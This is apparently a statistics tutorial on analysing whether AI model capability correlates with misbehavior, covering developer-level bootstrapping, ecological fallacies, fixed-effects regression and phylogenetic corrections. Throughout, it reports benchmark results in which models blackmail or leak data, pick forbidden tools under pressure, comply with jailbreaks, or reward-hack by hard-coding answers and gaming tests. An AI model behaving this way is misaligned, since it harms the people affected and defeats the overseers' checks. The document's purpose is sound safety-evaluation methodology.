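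Even a small sample can be enough to show that two correlations differ. Among 20 of the original models, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success on a set of retail tasks and −0.41 with safety on the blackmail-or-leak test. The second correlation minus the first was about −1.00, with a bootstrap interval of −1.48 to −0.49. Although the size of each correlation is uncertain, capability in this group was clearly more positively correlated with task success than with safety.

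### Resampling whole developers

A bootstrap that draws individual models treats models from the same developer as independent. To bootstrap by developer, the analyst draws developers at random with replacement, making as many draws as there are developers in the original sample, and includes all of a developer's models each time that developer is drawn. The analyst then recalculates the correlation, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

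The uncertainty interval can widen a lot when it allows for some models sharing a developer. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm scores with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Across 19 models from eight developers, the partial correlation after controlling for capability was 0.72. Fisher's formula, using $n-4$ instead of $n-3$ to account for the control variable, gives an interval of about 0.38 to 0.89. Bootstrapping by developer gave 0.17 to 0.97. Two other models had no usable AgentHarm score, and if both had scored 0.90 out of 1 for safety, the lower end would have dropped to −0.22.

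A simpler check is to leave out one developer at a time. When Wang and colleagues did this for the correlation of 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, it ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on which of eight developers they removed. Leaving out a different company could therefore change the result from a weak trade-off to a fairly substantial positive relationship. The range shows only the effect of removing one company, so it is not a confidence interval.

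A method called the jackknife turns such results into a standard error. For $G$ developers, let $d$ be the full estimate and $d_{(g)}$ the estimate without developer $g$. The formula that MacKinnon and colleagues give for regression coefficients becomes, for a single estimate,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g}\left(d_{(g)}-d\right)^2}$$

The correlations with task success and with safety differ by −1.00. Wang and colleagues published the nine values this difference takes when one developer is left out, which range from −1.16 without OpenAI to −0.90 without Cohere. Their squared deviations from −1.00 add up to 0.0636, so the standard error is $\sqrt{8/9 \times 0.0636}$, or 0.24. With only nine developers, the 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, from −1.55 to −0.45. Bootstrapping by developer gave −1.49 to −0.59. The two intervals are similar enough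 to trust the sign of the difference, since both are entirely below zero.

Both are rough with so few developers. When the analyst draws nine developers from nine with replacement, any given developer is missing from about 35% of the samples, and the result may jump whenever OpenAI, which supplied six of the original 22 models, is left out. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that standard errors calculated from groups tend to be too small when there are few groups, sometimes much too small, and that very unequal group sizes worsen the problem. Resampling also cannot account for a tenth developer whose models behave unlike those of any of the nine.

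They describe a check that suits this problem, called a placebo regression. The analyst replaces the variable of interest with random numbers that are similar within groups, runs the same test, and repeats this many times. Here the random numbers would replace capability and be similar among models from the same developer. If the test finds a significant relationship much more than 5% of the time, the intervals are too narrow.

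### Claims of no relationship

The same uncertainty applies to findings that capability and misbehavior are unrelated. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' LMArena ratings and their propensity to choose a forbidden tool, and concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from that propensity. LMArena is a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

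The correlation rests on 12 models from five developers. Fisher's standard error is $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.33, and the interval runs from −0.50 to 0.64. The data rule out a very strong correlation in either direction, but not one of 0.5, which most people would call important. If each developer's models counted as a single data point, the interval would run from −0.86 to 0.90 and rule out almost no possible correlation.

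Even the sign of the correlation is unclear. The plot's caption describes a weak positive correlation between capability and propensity, but the text describes one between capability and safety, defined as 100 minus the propensity score, so the two contradict each other. The discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion because the correlation is so close to zero, but anyone who combines this result with others needs to know which sign is right.

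Only testing more models can narrow the interval. Sehwag and colleagues used 5,874 tasks and ran the evaluation three times, and most models' overall scores varied by about one percentage point or less between runs. They already know quite precisely how these 12 models behave on the test, so adding more tasks would not have helped.

To claim that there is no relationship, an analyst needs to define which correlations are too small to matter. If those are correlations between −0.3 and 0.3, at least 44 independent models are needed for the whole 95% confidence interval to fall within that range when the observed correlation is exactly zero, and at least 91 when it is 0.10.

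Sehwag and colleagues' data do support their more modest claim that a more capable model is not automatically safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the highest rated, chose the forbidden tool in 79.0% of scenarios under pressure, while Claude Sonnet 4, also highly rated, did so in 12.2%. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that more capable models are always safer. Wang and colleagues worded their null result more cautiously. They found no significant link between three safety scores and task success after adjusting for capability, but noted that with about 18 models they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.62 or larger.

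### Outliers, narrow ranges and scores stuck at zero

Fisher's interval can be badly wrong when one model lies far from the rest. If capability and misbehavior are uncorrelated across 19 models, adding one model that is four standard deviations above their average on both raises the Pearson correlation from 0 to 0.44, just enough to be significant with 20 models. A Spearman correlation that started at zero would rise only to 0.14. Reporting both correlations is an easy safeguard. Another is to recompute the correlation leaving out each model in turn. Wang and colleagues did this for their correlation of −0.16, and it stayed between −0.25 and −0.12, so no single model was responsible for it.

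A narrow range of capability weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same. If an analyst keeps only models from the top of the range, so that the standard deviation of capability falls to a fraction $u$ of what it was, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

Halving the spread in capability lowers a correlation of 0.60 to 0.35. With 20 models, only the first would be statistically significant. The slope of the fitted line would stay the same, apart from noise, because each extra point of capability still goes with the same change in misbehavior. Comparisons between studies that cover different capability ranges should therefore use slopes as well as correlations.

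A misbehavior test can also be too mild to distinguish between models, which is called a floor effect. Without pressure, five of the 12 models in *PropensityBench* chose the forbidden tool in less than 5% of scenarios. Two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 3.7% and 3.6%. Under the strongest pressure, their rates were 77.8% and 12.2%, a difference that a correlation based on the no-pressure rates would miss.

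Wang and colleagues had the same kind of problem at the safe end of a safety scale. With a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request and tied for first place. Averaging over three prompts broke the ties and raised the partial correlation with AgentHarm from 0.50 to 0.72. Ranking the models does not solve this problem, because models with identical scores get the same rank.

### How many analyses one dataset allows

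An interval describes the uncertainty in one analysis that someone chose in advance. Analysts usually have many to choose from. The results published for *PropensityBench* include 11 misbehavior scores per model: one without pressure, and five each for tools with harmful-sounding and harmless-sounding names (an overall score and one for each of four areas of risk). An analyst could pair them with any of three capability measures, such as the LMArena rating, MMLU and GPQA, and calculate a Pearson or a Spearman correlation. There are also at least four defensible lists of models: all 12, only the eight commercial ones, all except the two with 8 billion weights, and all except the most extreme one. That allows

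$$11 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 = 264$$

different correlations. If capability had no relationship with any of the scores, about 13 of the 264 would be significant at the 5% level on average. The analyses overlap, so the false positives would tend to arrive in clusters, but the chance of finding at least one is still well above 5%. With 14 analyses that did not overlap at all, it would be 51%. Nothing suggests that Sehwag and colleagues searched in this way. They used the score that they define as their default, and they reported a near-zero result.

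The choice of metric can matter even when the models and their answers stay the same. Across 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that MMLU correlated at 0.76 with R-Judge's headline score, F1, but at only 0.16 with specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels harmless. F1 rewards catching unsafe records and gives no direct credit for recognizing harmless ones. A program that labeled every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.690, better than five of the 21 real models. R-Judge could therefore appear to measure mostly capability or hardly measure it at all, depending on which metric was plotted.

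The choice of scoring method also reversed the sign of a correlation. Among 18 models, the partial correlation between R-Judge and safety on the blackmail-or-leak test was 0.41 when Wang and colleagues scored R-Judge by specificity and −0.46 when they scored it by recall, the share of unsafe records that a model catches. Neither result was significant, but a researcher who tried only one scoring method could have come up with a plausible explanation for the result.

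The list of models may be the hardest choice to keep unbiased, because it often depends on which models were easy to test first. The correlation between MMLU and specificity was 0.85 among the first nine models. Fisher's interval for that result is 0.43 to 0.97, and the later figure of 0.16 is far below it. The interval accounts only for chance in random sampling, but researchers rarely choose their first nine models at random, and they are more likely to notice a correlation if it happens to be large.

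The best protection against cherry-picking is to choose the benchmark, the metric, the rules for including models and the type of correlation before seeing any misbehavior scores. With existing data, an analyst can run every defensible combination of these choices and report all the results. The choice of analysis matters little if 250 of 264 correlations are positive, but if half are negative, no single correlation should be presented as the main finding.

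Testing new models is an even stronger check, provided that the researchers decide beforehand what would count as failure. Wang and colleagues did this after finding a correlation of 0.41 between R-Judge specificity and blackmail-or-leak safety. They decided to stop pursuing the correlation if it fell below 0.30. With more models it fell to 0.23, and they stopped running R-Judge on new ones. They still call all their analyses exploratory, because they planned each stage after seeing the previous stage's results and nobody outside the team can verify when they wrote their rules.

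## Comparing models within and between developers

When an analyst plots models from several companies together, the correlation reflects both differences between weaker and stronger models within each company and differences between companies. These two patterns can point in opposite directions, so even a precisely estimated correlation may not show whether capability drives misbehavior.

### Literacy among states and among people

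Social scientists call a correlation among groups an ecological correlation. Ecological inference means drawing conclusions about the groups' members from group-level data. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to show how misleading this can be. He correlated illiteracy with race and with foreign birth among people aged ten and over.

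| Correlation of illiteracy with | Nine census divisions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being foreign-born | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

The correlation between illiteracy and race had the same sign at every level but was far weaker among individuals. The correlation between illiteracy and foreign birth changed sign. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, yet the divisions with the most immigrants tended to have the least illiteracy. Someone with only the figures for divisions would probably have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

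The group figures give the number of foreign-born people and the number of illiterate people in each division, but not how many people were both. Many values for that number fit the same totals, so the correlation among divisions does not determine the correlation among individuals. In a plot of capability against misbehavior, developers correspond to the divisions and models to the people.

The correlation between groups also depends on how the analyst draws them. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, simulated a map on which two variables had a correlation of 0.35, divided it into 400 small units, and joined the units into 20 connected zones in different ways. Depending on the zones, the correlation between their averages could be anything from −0.95 to 1.00. An analyst could group models by company, by country or by whether the weights are public, and should choose before looking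 at the misbehavior scores. The analyst also needs at least three groups, because the correlation across two is always 1 or −1 unless they tie on one measure.

### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds within each of several groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. The table shows six invented models from two developers.

| Developer | Capability | Misbehavior (%) |
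|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10 |
| P | 50 | 8 |
| P | 60 | 6 |
| Q | 60 | 30 |
| Q | 70 | 28 |
| Q | 80 | 26 |

Within each developer, models that score ten points higher on capability have misbehavior rates two percentage points lower. But across all six models, the correlation between capability and misbehavior is 0.66, because developer Q's models are both more capable and worse behaved.

Robinson compared group averages with individuals, while Simpson's paradox involves comparing the combined data with the data inside each group. Both problems arise because group averages can follow a different pattern from the groups' members. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* (Loney and Nagelkerke, 2014) cites the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's view that Simpson's paradox is not really a paradox and simply results from overlooking a confounder. In the invented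 example, the confounder is the developer.

### Which level a claim is about

Claims about capability and misbehavior can concern at least four levels, and each level needs its own data.

| Level | Example of a claim | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Response | A model is more likely to cheat on attempts where its first idea fails | Many attempts by one model at one task |
| Task | A model cheats more on tasks that it finds hard | One model's rate of cheating on many tasks |
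| Model | A developer's stronger models cheat more than its weaker ones | Several models from each developer |
| Developer | Companies with stronger models have models that cheat more | Averages for many developers |

A relationship at one level can be absent or reversed at another. *Fixed and random effects models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2019) gives an American example: richer states tend to elect Democrats, but within a state, richer voters tend to support Republicans.

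Language models can also show a strong correlation between groups that is nearly absent within them. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same questions in eight languages and measured how much their answers depended on their written reasoning. One test replaced a word of the reasoning with its opposite and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. On questions that mainly required knowledge, models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. The correlation between confidence and reliance was −0.97 across the eight languages, but −0.01 across individual answers within a language.

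The same model can also misbehave much more on some tasks than on others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on one of the 145 sound problems and on four of the nine faulty ones. This is evidence about which tasks lead GPT-5 to hard-code answers, but it does not show whether a more capable model would do so more often.

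None of these levels directly measures what capability does to a model. Each model has only one capability value on the plot, so the slope compares different models. Reading the slope as the effect of making one model more capable again requires the exchangeability assumption, that the weaker models behave as the stronger ones would have with less capability. This is more plausible for two models from one company than for two from different companies, but even models from the same company can differ in their post-training.

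### Splitting a correlation into two parts

An exact formula connects the correlation across all models with the correlations within and between developers. Huang proves it and notes that Robinson published an equivalent version:

$$r = \eta_x \eta_y \, r_B + \sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)} \; r_W$$

Here $\eta_x^2$ is the share of the variance in capability that lies between developers, and $\eta_y^2$ is the same share for misbehavior. The between-developer correlation, $r_B$, is the correlation between developers' average capability and average misbehavior, with each developer weighted by its number of models in the sample. The within-developer correlation, $r_W$, is the correlation between models' capability and misbehavior scores after subtracting their developer's average from each score.

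For the six invented models, 60% of the variance in capability and 97.4% of the variance in misbehavior lie between the two developers. The between-developer correlation is 1 and the within-developer correlation is −1, so the formula gives

$$0.764 \times 1 + 0.102 \times (-1) \approx 0.66$$

The correlation within developers is perfect, but it contributes little to the overall correlation because each developer's models differ so little in misbehavior. The overall correlation takes the opposite sign from the within-developer correlation whenever the between-developer term has the opposite sign from the within-developer term and is larger in magnitude.

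Slopes follow a simpler rule. If $b_B$ is the slope between developers and $b_W$ the slope within them, then

$$b = \eta_x^2 \, b_B + (1-\eta_x^2)\, b_W$$

In the example, the overall slope is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.2), or 0.52 percentage points of misbehavior per point of capability.

### Eighteen models from eight developers

Wang and colleagues published scores for 18 models that allow the same calculation with real data. Capability is the GPQA score that each model's provider reported, and safety is the score on AgentHarm, the test with harmful tasks. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models are safer. The table converts the safety scores to percentages.

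| Developer | Models | Average GPQA (%) | Average safety (%) | Correlation within developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 58.8 | 51.3 | 0.97 |
| Meta | 3 | 42.4 | 68.7 | −0.78 |
| Mistral | 3 | 35.1 | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Amazon | 2 | 44.5 | 75.5 | −1 |
| Google | 1 | 68.3 | 62.0 | |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 59.1 | 61.0 | |
| Qwen | 1 | 49.1 | 60.0 | |
| Anthropic | 1 | 33.3 | 81.0 | |

Across all 18 models, the Pearson correlation is 0.16, which looks like a weak relationship or none. About 62% of the variance in each measure lies between developers. The between-developer correlation is 0.08 and the within-developer correlation is 0.28. With more decimal places, the formula gives

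$$0.622 \times 0.084 + 0.378 \times 0.275 \approx 0.156$$

The within-developer correlation of 0.28 is an average of results that differ sharply. Among OpenAI's six models, safety rises almost linearly with capability. If the six models were independent, Fisher's confidence interval for their correlation would run from 0.73 to almost 1. The correlation is still 0.96 without o3-mini, the most capable and safest of the six. Without OpenAI, the within-developer correlation is −0.70.

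That negative figure is weak evidence, because it comes from only eight models. Amazon's correlation of −1 is meaningless because two models always fall on a line, and Amazon's two differ in safety by only one percentage point. A correlation from three models is hardly more informative. If capability and safety were unrelated and both normally distributed, about 43% of samples of three models would have a correlation at least as strong as Meta's, positive or negative. Fisher's formula cannot produce a confidence interval for three models, because it would require dividing by zero.

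Meta's result may also reflect a lack of skill, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Meta's smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest safety score of all 18 models, but it gave valid output on only 116 of 300 items in another test that required tool use. Counting failures as safe makes weak models look safer, so it cannot explain why OpenAI's weaker models scored as less safe than its stronger ones.

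The comparison between developers is just as fragile. If each developer's average counts once, the correlation between capability and safety is −0.03, with a Fisher interval of −0.72 to 0.69. Without Mistral, whose models scored low on both capability and safety, it becomes −0.78, though nothing in the scores justifies leaving Mistral out. An analyst who did so could report that developers with more capable models have less safe ones, while OpenAI's models alone would suggest that capability makes models safer.

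### Within-developer results from more models

Wang and colleagues also calculated correlations within each of the six developers that had at least four models in the larger set. They measured capability as the average of a model's MMLU and GPQA results. The table gives the Spearman correlations between capability and safety on the blackmail-or-leak test, and between capability and resistance to jailbreaks.

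| Developer | Blackmail-or-leak safety | Jailbreak safety | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.71 | 0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0.59 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen | −0.90 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | −0.14 | 0.26 | |

The averages are close to the correlations across all the models, which were −0.16 for the blackmail-or-leak test and 0.34 for jailbreaks, so confounding by developer does not seem to have distorted the overall figures much. But hardly any company's correlation is close to the average. On the blackmail-or-leak test, more capable models tended to be safer at OpenAI and Anthropic and less safe at the other four companies.

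Some of this disagreement is chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect Spearman correlation, positive or negative, occurs about 8% of the time when there is no relationship. A rough check is to square each correlation and multiply it by the number of models minus one. If capability and safety were unrelated within every developer, the results would average about 1. They average 2.0 for the blackmail-or-leak test and 1.4 for jailbreaks. This suggests real differences between developers on the first test, but there is too little data to establish them. Some developers' models also covered a narrow range of scores, which makes their correlations less reliable. Nearly all of Anthropic's models scored close to the maximum for safety.

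Gabor and colleagues ran ten models with the same agent software: five from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. They measured capability by the share of the programming problems that a model solved. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.7, reward hacking fell as capability rose, and it also fell over time. But across all ten models, reward hacking showed no significant trend over time.

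The decline in cheating at Anthropic is based on few models, and the oldest, Sonnet 3.7, was a clear outlier on problems with sound tests. The set of problems was also fixed, so the rate may have fallen because newer models could solve more of them without cheating. Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models now cheat on harder tasks instead.

### Regressions that separate developers

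Analysts can estimate within- and between-developer slopes with regression. Write $x_{ij}$ for the capability of model $i$ from developer $j$, and $y_{ij}$ for its misbehavior score. A regression with developer fixed effects gives each developer its own starting level, $\alpha_j$:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_W x_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The last term is the part of the score that the regression doesn't explain. Averaging the equation over developer $j$'s models and subtracting the result removes the starting level:

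$$y_{ij} - \bar{y}_j = \beta_W (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j) + (e_{ij} - \bar{e}_j)$$

The term $\alpha_j$ accounts for anything that raises or lowers the misbehavior of all of a developer's models by the same amount, such as a longstanding company rule about training data, even if nobody has measured it. But the regression doesn't explain differences between developers, and developers with only one model in the sample don't affect the slope.

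For the 18 models, the fixed-effects slope is 0.41 percentage points of AgentHarm safety per point of GPQA (95% interval −0.66 to 1.48). This slope is a weighted average of the separate slopes for OpenAI (1.16), Meta (−1.95), Mistral (−0.58) and Amazon (−0.20). Developers whose models vary more in capability get more weight, and OpenAI gets 71% of the total.

A regression with random intercepts treats the developers' starting levels as draws from a bell-shaped distribution:

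$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta x_{ij} + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $u_j$ is how far developer $j$'s starting level lies from the average. The regression allows for the resemblance among a developer's models, and it can use developers with only one. But it has a single slope, so it assumes that the relationship is the same within and between developers. If that is wrong, Bell and colleagues explain, the result is a blend of the two slopes, weighted by their precision:

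$$\beta = \frac{w_W \beta_W + w_B \beta_B}{w_W + w_B}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\text{SE}^2}$$

Suppose misbehavior falls by 0.2 points per point of capability within developers, with a standard error of 0.1, and rises by 1 point between developers, with a standard error of 0.2. Weighting each slope by the inverse of its squared standard error gives weights of 100 and 25, and a blended slope of 0.04. A reader would conclude that capability hardly matters, although it has a clear relationship with misbehavior both within and between developers.

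Bell and colleagues recommend starting with a within–between regression, which estimates the two slopes separately:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_W (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j) + \beta_B \bar{x}_j + u_j + e_{ij}$$

The slope $\beta_W$ is the one a fixed-effects model would estimate, and $\beta_B$ measures how developers' average misbehavior varies with their average capability. An analyst can test whether the two slopes are equal and combine them if they appear to be. With few developers, the test will often miss a real difference, so it is safer to report both slopes even when combining them.

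The relationship within developers may differ from one developer to another, as it seems to for OpenAI and Meta. Adding a random slope, $v_j(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)$, lets each developer's slope differ from the average by $v_j$. Bell and colleagues found in simulations that leaving out random slopes made the standard errors too small when the true slopes varied. But estimating how much slopes vary takes many developers with several models each, and only four of the eight developers in the example have more than one model.

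| Regression | What it estimates | Differences between developers that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | The slope within developers | All that affect a developer's models equally |
| Random intercepts | A blend of both slopes | Only those unrelated to developers' capability |
| Within–between | Both slopes separately | The same as fixed effects for the within slope, none for the between slope |

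These regressions can group models by more than their developer. Some models from one company are much more closely related than others, and a family tree can represent this better than a company name.

### What changes inside a developer

Fixed effects do not remove anything that varies among a developer's models. *Interpretation and identification of within-unit and cross-sectional variation in panel data models* argues against saying that fixed effects "control" for confounders. Controlling for something means measuring it and including it in the regression. Fixed effects only restrict the comparison to one kind of variation, so factors that do not vary in that way cannot affect the result.

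Suppose misbehavior also depends on the amount of honesty training, $s_{ij}$, with effect $\gamma$. After subtracting the developer's averages, the equation still contains

$$\gamma\,(s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j)$$

If a developer uses more honesty training on its more capable models, the regression's estimate of capability's effect includes some of the benefit of that training. For example, each new model might gain ten points of capability and receive enough extra honesty training to lower misbehavior by three percentage points. The fixed-effects slope would then be −0.3 even if capability had no effect on misbehavior.

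According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic's own tests flagged reward hacking in 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A fixed effect for Anthropic does not remove any of this difference, because both models are Anthropic's. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, but Anthropic may also have changed its graders or training data between the two models, and the regression cannot distinguish these explanations.

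Comparing models that a company releases together reduces this problem. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in three sizes on the same day. From smallest to largest, their GPQA scores were 50.3%, 65.0% and 66.3%, and their safety scores on AgentHarm were 42%, 51% and 60%. Changes in OpenAI's methods between release dates cannot explain the increase in safety scores, though differences in how it trained the three sizes could.

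### When the developer is the right level

Comparisons between developers also matter. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* describes the opposite of Robinson's problem, the atomistic fallacy, in which someone uses a relationship among individuals to draw conclusions about groups.

Loney and Nagelkerke note that some causes exist only at the group level, such as whether a person lives in a democracy. Others affect individuals through the group. For example, a person's risk of catching a sexually transmitted infection depends on how common it is in the population as well as on their own behavior. S. V. Subramanian and colleagues reanalyzed Robinson's own data and concluded that researchers need to consider both the individual and the context, according to Harvard Medical School.

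A company's training policy can affect all its models equally, causing differences between companies but not within them. Suppose one developer removes every grader that rewards cheating and another does not, and that all the first company's models cheat on 5% of tasks and all the second's on 25%. Because cheating rates don't vary within either company, company fixed effects would discard the entire difference. Resck and colleagues make the same point about languages. If the amount of text available in a language determines how much models rely on their reasoning, the relationship should appear when comparing languages but not when comparing answers in the same language.

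The results of Wang and colleagues fit the idea that developers matter. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini had similar capability scores but blackmailed or leaked in about 30%, 81% and 1% of decisions, respectively. The researchers also measured how much safety differed among the seven developers with at least three models, after adjusting for capability. On a scale where 0 means no difference beyond chance and 1 means that the developer accounts for all the remaining variation, they found 0.34 for the blackmail-or-leak test and 0.57 for jailbreaks. They don't claim that the developer caused these differences, because their capability score may not measure some skills that matter for agents.

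Developer averages are the right data for testing a claim about developers, such as "companies with the most capable models take more risks in training." The sample size is then the number of developers, which was only 12 even in the larger set of models. A correlation among these averages also would not show that making one company's model more capable would change how that model behaves.

Differences between groups can sometimes help test a claim about individuals if they act as an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause, shares no unmeasured causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Loney and Nagelkerke discuss laws that require bicycle helmets. Cyclists who choose to wear helmets may be more careful than those who don't, which confounds a comparison of individuals. A law makes both careful and careless cyclists wear helmets, so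 comparing injuries before and after it could avoid this confounding. In Australia, however, the law also seems to have discouraged children from cycling, which can reduce injuries whether or not helmets work.

A sudden increase in one developer's computing power may not isolate the effect of capability on misbehavior. It would raise the capability of the developer's next models for reasons unrelated to how they behave, but the developer could also spend the extra computing power on longer reinforcement learning or more safety training, either of which could change misbehavior directly.

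## Correcting for shared ancestry with methods from evolutionary biology

Company names are only a rough guide to which models are related, since a model distilled from another company's model may be more closely related to that model than to any of its own company's. Evolutionary biologists have worked on the same problem since the 1970s, because species also come in families within families. Their methods use a phylogeny, a family tree whose branch lengths show how much separate change to expect in each lineage.

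### Felsenstein's worst case

Biologists used to test whether animals with bigger bodies have proportionally bigger brains by plotting one point per species and fitting a line. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, argued that this overstates the evidence, because closely related species inherit similar brains and bodies from a common ancestor. One of his examples has eight species in four pairs of close relatives. An ordinary regression treats them as eight independent points, although the data contain little more information than four would.

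Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20. The two traits change at random and neither influences the other, but the ancestors of the two groups happened to drift apart on both. An ordinary regression still finds a significant slope. He reckons that the data contain closer to 3 independent points than 40.

The table shows a smaller version with eight invented models from two families.

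| Family A: capability | Family A: misbehavior (%) | Family B: capability | Family B: misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 42 | 12 | 72 | 32 |
| 40 | 12 | 70 | 32 |
| 42 | 10 | 72 | 30 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between capability and misbehavior is 0.99, with a Fisher interval of 0.96 to 0.999 that assumes the models are independent. Within each family, the correlation is exactly zero. The overall correlation comes from one divergence between the families' ancestors. Family B's ancestor ended up about 30 points higher in capability and 20 percentage points higher in misbehavior than family A's, and its descendants inherited both differences. A line through two family averages always fits perfectly, so this divergence cannot show whether capability and misbehavior tend to change together.

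Switching to a rank correlation does not help. In Felsenstein's simulated data, the Spearman correlation was almost significant too. Sampling at random does not help either. Felsenstein imagines two species that each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species. A biologist who draws 50 of the 200 at random still has two clusters, and will probably report a significant correlation. The same could happen to someone who samples models at random from a repository full of fine-tuned copies of two base models.

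Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that respond almost instantly to present conditions. If post-training erased every inherited influence on a model's conduct, ancestry would not matter for misbehavior. He doubted that traits often respond this way in nature, and wanted anyone who relies on the exception to say so.

### Independent contrasts on a four-model tree

Felsenstein's solution is to compare changes instead of species. He assumes that lineages evolve independently after they split, so the difference between two sister lineages depends only on events since their split. He also assumes that traits follow Brownian motion, changing in many small random steps that are equally likely to go up or down. The variance of the accumulated change is then proportional to the length of the branch.

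Suppose models A and B come from one base model, and C and D from another. Each model's own branch has length 2, and the branch leading to each base model has length 7.

| Model | Capability | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 12 |
| B | 54 | 10 |
| C | 65 | 21 |
| D | 71 | 25 |

1. Subtract one sister from the other. B minus A is 4 for capability and −2 for misbehavior. D minus C is 6 and 4.
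2. Divide each difference by the square root of the summed lengths of the two branches, here $\sqrt{2+2} = 2$. This puts all the differences on the same scale, and gives contrasts of (2, −1) and (3, 2).
3. Replace each pair with an estimate of its ancestor. The branches here are equally long, so the estimates are plain averages, (52, 11) and (68, 23). If the branches were unequal, the model on the shorter one would count for more.
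4. Lengthen each ancestor's branch to allow for the error in that estimate. For sister branches of lengths $v_1$ and $v_2$, the extra length is $v_1v_2/(v_1+v_2)$. Here it is 1, so each branch grows from 7 to 8.
5. Repeat the subtraction one level down. The ancestors differ by 16 and 12, and dividing by $\sqrt{8+8} = 4$ gives a third contrast, (4, 3).

The analyst then regresses the misbehavior contrasts on the capability contrasts, with a line forced through the origin. The order of subtraction was arbitrary, so replacing (2, −1) with (−2, 1) must not change the answer, and only a line through the origin guarantees that. Its slope is

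$$\frac{2 \times (-1) + 3 \times 2 + 4 \times 3}{2^2 + 3^2 + 4^2} = \frac{16}{29} \approx 0.55$$

An ordinary regression on the four models gives a slope of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.96. The contrasts have a correlation of 0.79, because the gap between the two base models now counts as one comparison out of three, and one of the other two goes the opposite way.

A simpler method, which a student suggested to Felsenstein, works when the full tree is unknown. The analyst picks pairs of species that are clearly each other's closest relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, and counts the pairs in which the same species is higher on both traits. For AI models, the pairs could be two sibling models from each developer. The test discards much of the data and has little power. With eight pairs, all eight must agree for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

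Felsenstein notes that this is essentially counting the families in which the slope is positive. On Wang and colleagues' blackmail-or-leak test, the slope had one sign for two of the six developers and the opposite sign for the other four. Six flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 69% of the time.

### Phylogenetic regression and Pagel's λ

Many biologists now use phylogenetic generalized least squares, which gives the same slope as independent contrasts under the same assumptions about how traits change. It uses the ordinary regression equation $y = X\beta + e$, where $y$ lists the misbehavior scores, $X$ has a column of ones and a column of capability scores, $\beta$ holds the intercept and slope, and $e$ holds the errors. Unlike ordinary regression, it allows the errors of related AI models to be correlated.

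A covariance matrix, $C$, describes how similar. The entry for two models is the length of the path they share, from the root of the tree to the point where they split. The diagonal entries are each model's full distance from the root. For the four models above,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 7 & 0 & 0 \\ 7 & 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 9 & 7 \\ 0 & 0 & 7 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The estimate of the intercept and slope is

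$$\hat{\beta} = (X^\top C^{-1} X)^{-1} X^\top C^{-1} y$$

This formula differs from the one for ordinary regression only in including $C^{-1}$, which gives less weight to what related models have in common and more to how they differ. The slope for the four models is again 0.55.

The tree may overstate how much relatives resemble one another. To adjust for this, we can multiply every off-diagonal entry of $C$ by Pagel's λ, a number usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the models count as unrelated and the slope is 0.71, as in ordinary regression. The slope is 0.67 at λ = 0.5 and 0.55 at λ = 1. Software usually picks the λ that makes the data most probable.

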